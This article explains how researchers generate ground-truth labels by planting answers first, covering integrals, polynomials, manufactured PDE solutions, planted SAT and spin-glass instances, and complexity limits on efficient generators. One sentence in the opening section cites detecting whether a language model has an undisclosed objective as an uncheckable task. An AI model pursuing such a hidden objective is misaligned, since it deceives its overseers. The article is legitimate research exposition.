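# Generating ground-truth labels for tasks whose answers cannot be checked directly

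## How a label can be known without solving the task

Developers normally train and score a machine-learning model on examples whose answers they already have. The answer they treat as correct is called the ground-truth label, and a single problem, such as one equation to solve or one program to search for bugs, is called an instance. Labels are often easy to produce. For example, people can see at a glance what a photograph shows. But for some tasks nobody can produce enough answers for training, and for others nobody can tell whether a proposed answer is right. One way around this is to choose the answer first and build the problem around it. The label is then correct by construction, and no one has to solve the problem. However, problems made this way may not resemble the ones people actually want solved.

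### Why labels run out

Boolean satisfiability is an example of a task whose problems can grow beyond the point where labels are available. A formula is a list of clauses, each joining a few true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. For example, "(x₁ or not x₂) and (x₂ or x₃)" is satisfiable because setting all three variables to true works, while "x₁ and not x₁" is unsatisfiable.

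Gal, Ascher and Haber (2026), in *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction*, timed two ways of making labelled formulas. The usual way is to draw formulas at random and run a solver on each. They drew theirs near the ratio of clauses to variables at which random formulas change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable. Producing one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable formula this way took about 9 milliseconds at 100 variables and 4,080 milliseconds at 250. A million such pairs at 250 variables would take about 47 days if produced one after another, and they extrapolate that a single pair at 500 variables would take more than a day. When they instead built the formulas around a chosen answer, a pair at 250 variables took about 9 milliseconds.

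A solution that takes too much computation to find can still be checked with very little. Given an assignment for a 250-variable formula, a program reads through the thousand or so clauses and confirms that each contains at least one true literal. The assignment is a certificate, a short piece of evidence that lets anyone check the answer quickly.

An unsatisfiable formula is harder to certify because there is no assignment to exhibit. A formula with 250 variables has about 10⁷⁵ possible assignments, and all of them have to fail. Solvers rule out large blocks of assignments by reasoning, but the record of that reasoning can become enormous. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check quickly, and coNP is the class in which every "no" has one. Satisfiability belongs to NP. It is also NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem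 in NP, and no fast general method for such problems is known. Most researchers assume that NP and coNP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do differ, no certificate format can give every unsatisfiable formula a short certificate, so a dataset that needs both "yes" and "no" labels has trouble with the "no" labels.

For some tasks, no procedure can check the answer. One example is listing every bug in a large program. Anybody can confirm a single bug by rerunning an input that crashes the program, but no test run or reviewer can confirm that the list is complete. Another example is determining whether a language model has an undisclosed objective.

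The nine cases below follow this order only roughly, because some tasks have both parts that are easy to check and parts that are not. The cases start with formulas and integrals and end with software bugs, causal graphs and hidden objectives.

### Choosing the answer first

*Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (Lample and Charton, 2019) compares two ways of generating data. Forward generation samples a problem and gets its answer from a solver or an expert. For integration, this means drawing a random function, asking a computer algebra program to integrate it, and discarding the function if the program fails. Backward generation samples an answer and derives a problem from it. To make an integration problem this way, one draws a random function, differentiates it, and stores the derivative as the problem and the original function as the answer. Unlike integration, differentiation always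 succeeds and is fast even for very long expressions. Backward generation depends on having an easy way to get from answer to problem, even when getting from problem to answer is hard or no method is known. An answer that is chosen first and has a problem built around it is called a planted solution.

Polynomials make a good worked example because the arithmetic fits on a page. The task is to find the real roots of a polynomial, the values of X at which it equals zero. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, start from the roots 3, 5 and 7. A polynomial is zero at 3 if it has the factor X − 3, so the three roots supply three factors. To these they add the factor X² + 1, which is never zero for a real X and so brings no further real root, and the constant 2, which moves no root. The result is

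2(X² + 1)(X − 3)(X − 5)(X − 7).

The label "3, 5, 7" is certainly right, even though nobody solved an equation to get it. But the expression is nearly useless as a training example, because a model can score perfectly by copying the numbers after the minus signs, without learning anything about roots.

The remedy is to multiply out. The three linear factors give X³ − 15X² + 71X − 105, and multiplying this by X² + 1 and then by 2 gives

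2X⁵ − 30X⁴ + 144X³ − 240X² + 142X − 210.

This is the same polynomial with the same label, but the roots are no longer visible in the expression, so a model has to compute them. A reader can check the label by substituting 3 for X, which gives 486 − 2430 + 3888 − 2160 + 426 − 210 = 0.

In *Computing the roots of polynomials*, Charton sampled roots, multiplied out the corresponding factors to get polynomials of degree 3 to 6, and trained a transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) on about 120 million of these polynomials. The network received only the coefficients, rounded to three significant digits, and had to output all the roots, including complex ones. It predicted every root to within 5% of its true value for 61.3% of new polynomials, and at least one root for 97.2%. The rate for predicting every root fell from 86.1% at degree 3 to 36.5% at degree 6.

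This method was not strictly necessary for polynomials, since good numerical algorithms can find their roots. Charton used it for speed and to avoid relying on an outside solver. His test polynomials came from the same generator as the training ones, so the percentages measure the network's performance on that generator's output and may not hold for polynomials from other sources.

### Manufactured solutions

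Numerical analysts used the same inversion well before anyone trained networks on it. To test a program that solves differential equations approximately, they need a problem whose exact solution they know. Exact solutions are hard to derive, and most known ones are for simplified problems that leave much of the program unused. *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (Salari and Knupp, 2000) gives a general procedure for making up the solution instead.

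The equation can be written as Du = f, where u is the unknown solution, D stands for the derivatives and other operations applied to u, and f is a given source. Solving for u from a given f, as is traditional, is hard, so in the manufactured approach we choose u first and compute f = Du by ordinary differentiation.

NETL's *MMS Procedure Overview*, from a manual of the US National Energy Technology Laboratory, takes Burgers' equation, u_t + u·u_x = α·u_xx, where the subscripts mark derivatives in time t and position x. The made-up solution is U = A + sin(x + Ct), with A and C constant. It does not satisfy the equation. Moving everything to the left-hand side and substituting U leaves a remainder of

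(A + C)cos(x + Ct) + sin(x + Ct)cos(x + Ct) + α sin(x + Ct).

If the tester adds this remainder to the right-hand side as a source term, U solves the amended equation exactly. The tester then runs the program on the amended equation, with starting and boundary values taken from U, and compares the output with U on finer and finer grids. If the program is correct, the error shrinks at the rate theory predicts for the numerical method. According to Salari and Knupp, the procedure can expose any coding mistake that alters this rate, though their blind tests also found kinds of mistake it cannot expose.

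In *Verification of Transport Codes by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, Pautz applied the method to Attila, a Los Alamos program for calculating radiation transport, and found mistakes in the input routines, divisions by zero and faulty handling of boundary data.

It doesn't matter that the sine wave describes no real flow, because, as Pautz observes, the program solves the same equations in the same manner whether the problem is real or artificial. The analogy with machine learning does not hold here. Programmers wrote Attila's rules before any test problem existed, whereas a trained model gets its rule from the examples and can pick up whatever is peculiar to them. An unrealistic problem is therefore harmless for testing a fixed program, but may not be for training a model or for predicting from its score how it will do on real problems.

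### How constructed data can mislead

Alfarano and colleagues name three difficulties with backward generation, and the polynomial can illustrate each of them.

An instance may reveal its answer, as the factored form does. A construction artifact is a regularity that comes from how someone made the instances, not from the task. A shortcut is a rule that gets the right label on constructed data without doing the intended task. Artifacts can be less visible than a root printed in the question. *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) mentions the trivial case of a dataset in which all the positive instances are shorter than the negative ones. A model could then score perfectly by measuring length.

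Sampling answers can also yield unusual problems, even when nothing leaks. Charton drew real roots evenly from a fixed range and gave each pair of roots a one-half chance of being complex. Polynomials with random coefficients, or ones collected from engineering work, would have a different mix of roots. A difference between the instances used to train or test a model and those it is meant to handle is called a distribution shift. Lample and Charton observed one in their integrals, where backward generation tends to produce long problems with short answers and forward generation does the reverse. Forward generation is not a neutral standard either, because it keeps only the problems that the solver could solve.

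A generator may still reach only an easier part of the task. Suppose it always picks whole-number roots, as in the example. A whole-number root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients must divide the constant term, here 210. Negative values of X cannot be roots, because they make every term of the multiplied-out polynomial negative. That leaves the 16 positive divisors of 210, and a model could try them all. This method fails on X² − 2, which has irrational roots, but the generator would never produce that polynomial.

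The last two difficulties look alike but need different fixes. If the generator produces some kind of problem too rarely, a larger sample or a different weighting will supply more of it. If the generator cannot produce that kind at all, the only fix is to change the generator. For some tasks, even changing the generator has limits. Yehuda and colleagues proved that, unless NP equals coNP, every polynomial-time generator for an NP-hard yes-or-no problem draws its instances from an easier sub-problem.

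Construction can also produce wrong labels, because it guarantees only what the builder put in. For example, a polynomial built by multiplying X − 3, X − 5, X − 7 and X² + 1 is guaranteed to have 3, 5 and 7 as roots, but the factor X² + 1 adds two complex roots, i and −i. The label "3, 5, 7" is therefore correct if the task asks for the real roots, but incorrect if it asks for all roots. The problem is more serious with inserted bugs. Someone who inserts ten bugs into a program knows about those ten, but a label that declares the rest of the code sound is false if the original programmers left bugs of their own.

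A grader can make a similar mistake when a problem has several correct answers. Gal and colleagues point out that a formula built around one planted satisfying assignment may have many others. The label "satisfiable" is then correct, but a grader that accepts only the planted assignment will reject the others.

Wrong labels and unrepresentative instances require different checks. Where a certificate exists, checking it exposes a wrong label, one instance at a time. Checking labels cannot show that the instances are unrepresentative, because that requires instances from another source, with labels obtained some other way. Researchers construct data because such instances are scarce, so in practice they often use a small set that a slow solver can still label.

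### Other sources of labels

The main alternatives to construction are labels from solvers and labels from experts. Solvers can label only problems small enough to solve in a reasonable time, while expert labels take hours of skilled work and are only as reliable as the experts. Where neither is practical, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, do without an answer key. They count an answer as correct if no critic model can substantiate an objection to it, and people rule only on objections that a panel of judge models cannot settle unanimously. Their trial on 352 mathematics questions and eight models took about 90 person-hours of labelling, and they concede that an answer accepted this way may still be wrong.

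## Satisfiability formulas built around a hidden solution

In k-SAT, each clause has exactly k literals (variables or their negations), all on different variables. A 3-SAT formula with four variables and three clauses looks like this:

(x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or x₄) and (not x₂ or not x₃ or not x₄).

A single clause rules out only one of the eight ways to set its three variables. The first clause above, for example, fails only if x₁ and x₃ are false and x₂ is true. Formulas become hard to solve when many clauses share variables. Large random 3-SAT formulas change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable at about 4.27 clauses per variable, and they are hardest to solve near that density.

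Some solvers search for a satisfying assignment but cannot prove that none exists. When such a solver finds no assignment for a random formula, its developer cannot tell whether the solver failed or the formula has no solution. Developers usually filter out unsatisfiable formulas with a complete solver, but Achlioptas, Jia and Moore point out in *Hiding Satisfying Assignments* that this restricts the test to formulas the complete solver can handle. Building a formula around a known assignment avoids this limit because the formula is certain to be satisfiable. Cryptographers can also use such formulas as one-way functions, and people who train neural networks on formulas or set satisfiability puzzles for language models need the labels.

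### Naive planting and the majority vote

The simplest generator randomly sets each variable to true or false to create the hidden assignment A. It then draws random clauses, each with three random variables and random negations, and discards every clause that A violates, until it has enough. It discards only about one clause in eight, so generating large formulas takes little computation.

The hidden solution A always satisfies the formula because the generator rejects every clause that A violates, but these rejections also reveal information about A. Suppose A sets x₁, x₂ and x₃ to true. Of the eight possible clauses on these variables, the generator rejects only "not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃". In the remaining seven, x₁ appears four times unnegated and three times negated. The same 4-to-3 split in favor of A's value holds for any variable and any A, so each literal agrees with A with probability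 4/7, compared with 1/2 in an ordinary random formula. A solver can use this artifact of the construction as a shortcut, setting each variable to true if it appears more often unnegated than negated, and to false otherwise.

This majority vote recovers more of A when there are more clauses per variable. With r clauses per variable, a variable appears in about 3r clauses. Appearances that agree with A outnumber the others by 3r/7 on average, with a standard deviation of about √(3r). At 4.2 clauses per variable, a variable has about 12.6 appearances, split 7.2 to 5.4 on average. The lead of 1.8 is half the standard deviation of 3.5, and the normal approximation gives 69% of variables right, with ties broken at random. At 100 clauses per variable, the 300 appearances split 171 to 129 on average. The lead of 43 is almost two and a half standard deviations, and the vote gets more than 99% of variables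 right.

A solver can profit from the bias without counting votes. Achlioptas and colleagues calculate how well other assignments do on a naively planted formula. For 3-SAT, an assignment that agrees with A on a fraction α of the variables satisfies a random clause with probability

1 − (1 − α³)/7.

A random assignment has α near 1/2 and satisfies 7/8 of the clauses, as it would in an unplanted formula. But the probability of satisfying a clause rises steadily with α, so changes that bring an assignment closer to A tend to satisfy more clauses. The solver WalkSAT starts from a random assignment and flips one variable at a time, partly at random and partly to reduce the number of violated clauses, so it drifts towards A on these formulas.

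### Hiding two opposite assignments

Achlioptas and colleagues cancelled the drift by hiding A together with its complement, the assignment that gives every variable the opposite value. Their generator rejects any clause that either assignment violates, so each remaining clause has at least one true and one false literal under A. Six of the eight sign patterns remain, with x₁ positive in three and negated in three, so the vote is no better than guessing. The probability above becomes 1 − α(1 − α)/2, which is lowest at α = 1/2 and rises equally on both sides. It is flat around a random starting point, so it doesn't steer WalkSAT in either direction.

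Their experiments compared formulas with two, one and no hidden assignments. On formulas with 10,000 variables and densities below the satisfiability threshold, WalkSAT needed as many flips with two hidden assignments as with none, and near 4.2 clauses per variable, 100 million flips were no longer enough. It needed far fewer flips with one hidden assignment. At densities from 20 to 60 clauses per variable, zChaff, a complete solver, made 100 to 100,000 times fewer branching decisions on formulas with one hidden assignment than on the other two kinds.

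Satz, another complete solver, took roughly equal effort on all three kinds. It always tries "false" before "true", whatever the balance of literals, so the bias does not help it. Testing with Satz alone would have made naive planting look safe.

The flatness holds only at the midpoint. When Achlioptas and colleagues started WalkSAT from an assignment that agreed with one of the hidden pair on 75% of the variables, it finished about as fast as on naively planted formulas. A random start almost never agrees that closely with either hidden assignment, but the search can leave the midpoint by chance. Jia, Moore and Strain (2005) say in *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively* that once a few variables match one of the hidden assignments, neighbouring variables develop correlations consistent with it. They also say that WalkSAT solves formulas with a hidden pair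 in polynomial time.

### Weighting clauses against the vote

Jia and colleagues went back to a single hidden assignment and changed how often each kind of clause appears. A clause with t literals that are true under A gets a weight proportional to qᵗ, for some q below 1, so that clauses which A satisfies several times over become rarer. (Naive planting is the case q = 1.) Three of the seven permitted sign patterns have one true literal, three have two and one has three. Adding up the weights, a literal agrees with A with probability

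(1 + q)² / (3 + 3q + q²).

At q = 1 this is 4/7, as before. It equals 1/2 when q² + q = 1, or q ≈ 0.618. Below that value, in formulas the paper calls deceptive, the literals disagree with A more often than they agree, so a solver that follows the majority moves away from the solution.

zChaff took about as long to solve the balanced formulas as random formulas of the same density. Survey propagation, a solver derived from statistical physics, began to fail on them at about 4.25 clauses per variable, the same density at which it fails on random formulas, though it could solve naively planted ones up to 5.6. The deceptive formulas were even harder for WalkSAT. It could not solve those with only 200 variables and q = 0.4 within its limit of 100 million steps once the density passed about 5. At lower densities they were easy, because they had other solutions far from A and the deception led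 the solvers to those.

Deceptive formulas mislead only a solver that follows the majority vote. Someone who knows how the formulas were made can reverse the vote, because a bias against A is as informative as a bias towards it. At q = 0.3, a literal agrees with A 42% of the time. At 5.5 clauses per variable, setting every variable against the majority gets about 73% of them right, while the ordinary vote on a naively planted formula of the same density gets 72%.

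Balanced formulas have no such bias, but their pairs of literals still reveal information about A. Two literals in a balanced planted clause have the same truth value under A only 38% of the time, compared with half the time in a random clause, because most planted clauses have one or two true literals and few have three. If x₁ and "not x₅" appear in the same clause, that is weak evidence that one literal is true and the other false, which would make x₁ and x₅ equal. Each clue is weak, but every clause in the formula provides three. Hiding two opposite assignments reveals more, because two literals in a clause then match only a third of the time.

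### Quiet planting

Each of these repairs blocks a particular attack. In *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2009) aimed more generally to create planted problems with the same statistical properties as random ones. They called this quiet planting and showed it for graph colouring, where the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. The generator gives each point a random colour and then adds random links between points of different colours. Since the colours are interchangeable, nothing about a single point reveals its colour.

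The planted colouring becomes easy to find when the network has enough links. Belief propagation is an algorithm that repeatedly updates estimates of each variable's value from its neighbours' estimates. With c colours, it moves to the planted colouring by itself once the average point has more than (c − 1)² links, which is 16 links for five colours. Between the density at which random networks stop being colourable and this threshold, none of the solvers that Krzakala and Zdeborová tried could find a solution in polynomial time. There is no such hard range for three colours.

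They also said that their results do not apply to random satisfiability. Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová (2012) addressed that case in *Reweighted belief propagation and quiet planting for random K-SAT*. They explained that naive planting is not quiet because it produces too many formulas with many solutions. A generator that picks an assignment first and a formula second can reach a formula through any of its solutions, so a formula with twice as many solutions is twice as likely to appear. Weighting the clauses changes this, because each solution then counts according to how many literals it makes true in each clause. If the weights balance the literals, the weighted total of solutions hardly varies between formulas up to a certain density, and planted formulas become statistically equivalent to random ones as the number of variables grows.

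The balanced weights of Jia and colleagues, with q = 0.618, are one choice with this property. The densities for those weights and their equivalents for longer clauses, in clauses per variable, are as follows.

| Literals per clause | Random formulas satisfiable up to | Planting quiet up to | Belief propagation finds the plant above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.27 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| 4 | 9.93 | 8.40 | 10.91 |
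| 5 | 21.12 | 19.30 | 35.40 |
| 6 | 43.4 | 41.3 | 111.1 |

For 3-SAT, planting stops being quiet at a density of 2.99, well below the densities where formulas are hard. From the same point on, belief propagation with matching weights converges on the hidden assignment. Both happen because the truth values of two literals in a clause are correlated. Krzakala and colleagues derive that belief propagation succeeds on 3-SAT at a density of 1/(6c²), where c is this correlation. A 38% chance of matching means c = −0.236, which gives 2.99. Planting two opposite assignments means c = −1/3, which gives 1.5. With four or more literals per clause, there is a range of densities in which belief propagation does not find the planted assignment.

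The thresholds come from the cavity method, a technique from statistical physics. Its users regard its results as probably exact, but most of those for K-SAT remain unproved. The thresholds also describe very large formulas, so a formula with a few hundred variables may behave differently.

### Signs that look random in small groups

The formula 1/(6c²) is a reason to remove the correlation between pairs as well. For 3-SAT, the generator can do this by keeping a clause only if A makes an odd number of its literals true. This leaves four sign patterns, three with one true literal and one with three, so A satisfies every clause. For any truth values of two of the literals, exactly one value of the third makes the count odd. Single literals and pairs therefore have the same distribution as in a random formula, and the pattern shows only when all three literals are considered together.

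| 3-SAT clauses | A literal is true under A | Two literals of a clause match |
|---|---|---|
| Random, nothing planted | 50% | 50% |
| Naive planting | 57% | 43% |
| Two opposite assignments | 50% | 33% |
| Weighted, q = 0.3 | 42% | 35% |
| Weighted, q = 0.618 | 50% | 38% |
| Odd number of true literals | 50% | 50% |

*On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* (Feldman, Perkins and Vempala, 2013) turned this into a general measure called distribution complexity. A planting method's distribution complexity r is the size of the smallest group of literals in a clause whose truth values under A are not uniformly random. Naive planting has r = 1, the balanced methods above have r = 2, and the odd-number rule has r = k, the largest possible value.

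They then proved that statistical-query algorithms need at least about n^(r/2) clauses, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of variables. Such an algorithm can only query averages over the distribution that clauses come from, such as how often x₁₇ appears without negation, and cannot access individual clauses. Each answer has an error like that of a finite sample. The majority vote is a statistical-query algorithm, and so are versions of most standard methods, including gradient-based and spectral ones. The lower bound does not rest on an unproved assumption such as NP differing from coNP, and known algorithms match it.

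For 3-SAT with n = 10,000 variables and the odd-number rule, the planted assignment becomes the only solution, and identifiable in principle, at around n log n clauses, or about 92,000. The bound for statistical queries is n^1.5, or one million clauses (both figures ignore constant factors). Roughly, averages fail because there are about 170 billion ways to choose three variables out of 10,000, so a formula with 92,000 clauses has almost no repeated triples to average over.

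### Gaussian elimination and noise

Yet a school method solves these formulas quickly. Write true as 1 and false as 0, and do arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. "An odd number of literals is true" is then a linear equation. For the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" it reads

x₁ + (1 + x₂) + x₃ = 1, or x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 0.

Each clause gives one such equation. Once the clauses give n independent equations, Gaussian elimination solves the system in about n³ steps by adding equations together to remove variables one by one. This planting is called XOR-SAT, after the "exclusive or" operation, which adds bits modulo 2. Elimination does not contradict the lower bound, because it combines particular equations exactly rather than taking an average.

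Elimination also fails if a few of the equations are wrong. Suppose that in 5% of the clauses A makes two literals true, where the rule calls for one or three. A still satisfies the whole formula, but the equations read off those clauses are false, and nobody can tell which ones. Elimination adds equations together, and a sum of 50 equations that are each wrong with probability 5% is right with probability 50.3%, barely better than guessing.

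Noise of this kind brings back some correlation between pairs of literals. If the generator keeps single literals balanced, two literals now match 48.3% of the time, and belief propagation succeeds at about 150 clauses per variable, according to the formula of Krzakala and colleagues. Below that density, neither attack works. Krzakala and colleagues treat the odd-number rule and the pair of opposite assignments as the two ends of a single range of weightings. They identify a region within that range where planted 3-SAT formulas were the hardest satisfiable benchmarks they knew of. No proof rules out another fast algorithm for solving these formulas.

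### Many solutions from error-correcting codes

A benchmark may need several hidden solutions at chosen distances from one another. The earlier constructions cannot provide this in general, because they draw each clause's pattern of true and false literals from the same distribution, whichever variables the clause contains. *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* (Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rules out a second planted solution that differs from the first in exactly k variables. The paper's method lets the signs of the literals depend on which variables the clause contains.

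The generator uses a binary linear code, written [k, t, r]. This is a set of 2ᵗ strings of k bits, any two of which differ in at least r places. The set contains every combination of t basic strings added modulo 2. Each basic string marks some positions in a clause, and the generator imposes one odd-or-even condition on the signs at those positions.

The code with k = 3, t = 2 and r = 2 has basic strings 110 and 011, and it can hide three assignments. Suppose they give the variables a, b and c of some clause the values 111, 001 and 100. The string 110 marks a and b. The first two assignments set a and b equal, so if exactly one of the two variables carries a negation, exactly one of those literals is true under either assignment. That takes care of two assignments. The string 011 marks b and c, which the remaining assignment also sets equal, so again exactly one of the two must carry a negation.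 Only two clauses meet both conditions:

(a or not b or c) and (not a or b or not c).

All three assignments satisfy both clauses, and each variable appears once negated and once unnegated across the two clauses. In general, each condition can handle at least half of the remaining assignments, so t conditions are enough for 2ᵗ − 1 assignments. The minimum distance r ensures that every combination of conditions involves at least r positions, so any r − 1 literals look uniformly random.

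Hiding more solutions conceals them less well. A well-known code with k = 7, t = 4 and r = 3 can be used to hide 15 solutions in clauses of seven literals, with a lower bound of about n^1.5 clauses, compared with n^3.5 for a single solution hidden by the odd-number rule in clauses of the same length. The method also has to apply the same random pattern of flips to every solution, since otherwise an algorithm could test the expected assignments directly. The flips leave the distances between the solutions unchanged.

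The theorem shows that statistical-query algorithms cannot distinguish these formulas from uniformly random ones below about n^(r/2) clauses. It applies only to that kind of algorithm, and Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on Gaussian elimination solve their formulas unless the generator adds some noise. It also can't be used to predict how long a given solver will take on a formula with 300 variables, because it gives a growth rate without the constants. They report that a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA used their formulas to test solvers, and that these formulas were among the most challenging it had.

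### Formulas made from prime numbers

All the formulas so far consist of random clauses, while formulas from hardware design or planning have structure. Hen (2026), in *Planted-solution SAT and Ising benchmarks from integer factorization*, generates structured formulas from multiplication. He picks two primes p and q, multiplies them to get N, and writes out the binary multiplication as logical constraints, with the bits of N given and the bits of p and q as unknown variables. A satisfying assignment is then a factorization of N, which Hen already knows because he started from p and q.

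In 11 × 13 = 143, both factors have four bits. The last bit of 143 is 1, so both factors must also end in 1. The next bit of 143 is also 1, so exactly one of the factors has a 1 as its second-to-last bit. Deductions like these shrink the formula from 168 variables and 552 clauses to 29 variables and 102 clauses. They remove a smaller share of the formula when the factors are larger.

Before simplification, the formula for d-bit factors has 2d + d² + d²(d − 1)² variables, which grows as d⁴. The number grows this fast because the encoding adds the entries in each column two at a time, and every addition sends a carry into the next column. The carries therefore run through d² columns, although the product has at most 2d bits. Ordinary long multiplication needs only about d² one-bit additions.

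Hen ran two leading solvers, Kissat and CaDiCaL, on factors of 8 to 27 bits. For both, the median time about doubled with each added bit and reached roughly 10,000 seconds at 27 bits. The time for trial division, which tests every possible divisor in turn, also doubles with each added bit, but an ordinary computer can test the roughly 134 million candidates at 27 bits in seconds. Someone who recognises the multiplication and recovers N can therefore find the planted solution much faster than a general solver can. Hen cautions that the presumed hardness of factoring does not automatically carry over to a particular encoding, and that the trend may not continue for larger factors.

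When both primes have d bits and differ, the formula has exactly two satisfying assignments, one for each order of the factors. A grader therefore knows every correct answer, which is not the case with random planted formulas.

### Planted spin glasses

Hen also converts his formulas into spin glasses, the form of problem that quantum annealers accept. These machines are built to settle into a state of low energy. A spin glass is a collection of variables with values +1 or −1, in which each coupled pair raises or lowers the total energy depending on whether its two values are equal. The task is to find the configuration with the lowest total energy. Anyone can compute the energy of a proposed configuration, but in general no short certificate shows that it is the lowest. Without a planted solution, a tester often cannot tell whether a machine has found the best answer or only a good one.

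Planting a solution supplies the missing label. Hen turns each logical constraint into a small energy term that is zero when the constraint holds and at least 2 when it does not. The hidden solution brings every term to zero, so its total energy is the lowest possible. In 2015, he and several co-authors had used planted spin glasses to look for a quantum speed-up. Other tests have compared quantum and classical heuristics on planted XOR-SAT problems. Gaussian elimination solves those problems on an ordinary computer, so better results from a quantum machine would show an advantage only over other heuristics.

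## Classifiers trained on constructed yes-or-no problems

The solvers above follow fixed rules, only some of which happen to benefit from how the formulas were constructed, but a neural network can learn to exploit the construction during training. The risk is greatest when the label is a single bit, because a correct "yes" doesn't show how the network reached it.

### Query containment and rewritten problems

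In 2020, Yehuda and colleagues demonstrated this with a database problem, conjunctive query containment. A conjunctive query asks for everything in a database that meets a list of conditions joined by "and". Suppose the database lists direct flights, and consider two queries:

- P: the cities x with a flight from x to some city y and a flight from y back to x.
- Q: the cities x with a flight from x to some city y and a flight from y to some city z.

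P is contained in Q if Q returns every city that P returns, whatever flights the database lists. That is true here because z can be the same city as x. Q is not contained in P, because if the only flights go from Paris to Rome and from Rome to Athens, Q returns Paris and P returns nothing. Database programs can use containment to find conditions that don't change a query's results.

A "yes" has a short certificate, a mapping that replaces each variable of Q with a variable of P so that every condition of Q becomes a condition of P. In the example, x replaces z, and x and y stay as they are. Such a mapping exists whenever P is contained in Q, so a "no" means that every possible mapping fails. Two queries with ten variables each allow about a billion mappings, and deciding whether one query is contained in another is NP-hard.

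Yehuda and colleagues drew pairs of queries from the phase transition, the range where the answers change from mostly one to mostly the other, and labelled them with Vampire, an automatic theorem prover. They made 99 more pairs from each of these seeds, using rewrites that cannot change the answer. Renaming the variables would be one such rewrite, and so would adding a condition to P when the label is "yes", since this can only remove cities from P's result. A million labelled pairs therefore need only ten thousand runs of the prover.

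The network that Yehuda and colleagues trained on this data correctly classified 94.2% of new pairs from the same generator. On two test sets in which the prover had labelled every pair, they report accuracies of 80.4% (ALL-CQC) and 64.7% (µ(10, 8)). A program that always answered "no" would have scored above 90% on one of these two sets, which is higher than the network scored on either.

The labels were correct, since the prover had supplied them for the seeds and the rewrites preserved them. But the problems were unrepresentative, and the usual check, testing on held-out generated data, would have produced only the 94.2% score. The scores show that the network had not learned to decide containment in general, but not which regularities it had learned.

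### Why an efficient generator samples an easier problem

Better rewriting rules might have narrowed the gap, but the theorem from the first section limits what any efficient generator can cover. Yehuda and colleagues prove it by treating the generator's random bits as a certificate.

1. A generator is a program that takes random bits and outputs an instance with its correct label. If it runs in polynomial time, it can use only a polynomial number of bits.
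2. Once the bits are fixed, so is the output. Anyone who has the bits can rerun the program and see it produce the same instance with the same label. The bits therefore certify the label, and they do so for "no" as well as for "yes".
3. Now take the task of labelling only those instances that the generator can produce. Both answers have short certificates, so this sampled task lies in both NP and coNP.
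4. Suppose the sampled task were NP-hard. Then a fast translation would turn any formula into an instance of the sampled task with the same answer. To certify that a formula is unsatisfiable, one would translate it and exhibit the bits from which the generator makes the translated instance with the label "no". Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short certificate, and NP would equal coNP.

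Anyone who believes that the two classes differ should therefore expect the sampled task to be easier than the full one. The argument also applies to rewriting, because a developer can store a fixed list of seeds in the generator and then produce new instances quickly, however long the solver took on the seeds. It does not apply if the developer keeps running a solver on new and larger problems, because that generator does not run in polynomial time.

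How much easier the sampled task becomes depends on the problem and the generator. Yehuda and colleagues also prove that there is a language (complexity theory's term for a yes-or-no problem) whose generated samples are trivial to classify. This result covers one language and does not imply that generated formulas or queries are trivial to classify. The researchers conclude that machine learning cannot solve computationally hard problems if it needs a dense and uniform sample of them for training.

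### Hard problems that come with their answers

Factoring suggests that a task can be too hard to solve in practice even if it is not NP-hard. For N = 143, the answer to the question "Does N have a prime factor no larger than k?" is "yes" if k is 12 and "no" if k is 10. The factorization 11 × 13 proves both answers, because anyone can quickly multiply the two numbers and check that they are prime. The question therefore lies in both NP and coNP, like the sampled task in the proof. But nobody knows a fast way to answer it on an ordinary computer when N has many hundreds of digits. Anyone who could answer it quickly could also find N's smallest prime factor quickly, by repeatedly halving the range in which the factor can lie. A generator, however, can produce labelled examples with little computation by choosing two primes, multiplying them and picking a k.

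Cryptographers study the general case under the name of one-way functions. A one-way function f is easy to compute, but no efficient program can recover a suitable x from f(x) for more than a negligible share of randomly chosen x. The survey *Average-Case Complexity* explains that any such function supplies a search problem that is intractable on random inputs. To create an instance by backward generation, the problem setter chooses x at random, publishes f(x), and asks for an input that produces it.

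Russell Impagliazzo observed that the converse holds. Suppose an efficient generator produces instances together with their solutions, and the instances are hard to solve without seeing those solutions. Let f be the function that maps the generator's random bits to the instance alone. Anyone who could invert f efficiently could find bits that produce a given instance, run the generator on them, and read off a solution. Since the instances are hard, f must be one-way. Efficient generators of hard solved instances therefore exist if and only if one-way functions do.

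A similar construction gives yes-or-no labels. Suppose f is also one-to-one. Each problem supplies f(x) and a random selection of positions in x, and the task is to decide whether the bits of x at those positions add up to an odd number. Goldreich and Levin proved in 1989 that any efficient program that is right noticeably more than half the time could be turned into one that inverts f. The generator knows every label, the two answers are about equally common, and no efficient classifier does much better than tossing a coin. These problems would be useless as training data because there is no efficient rule for a network to learn.

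All of this depends on one-way functions existing, which nobody has proved. They cannot exist if every problem in NP has a fast algorithm. According to *Average-Case Complexity*, it is a long-standing open question whether they must exist if some problem in NP has no fast algorithm. This is hard to settle because a problem can have some hard instances even when the ones a generator typically produces are all easy.

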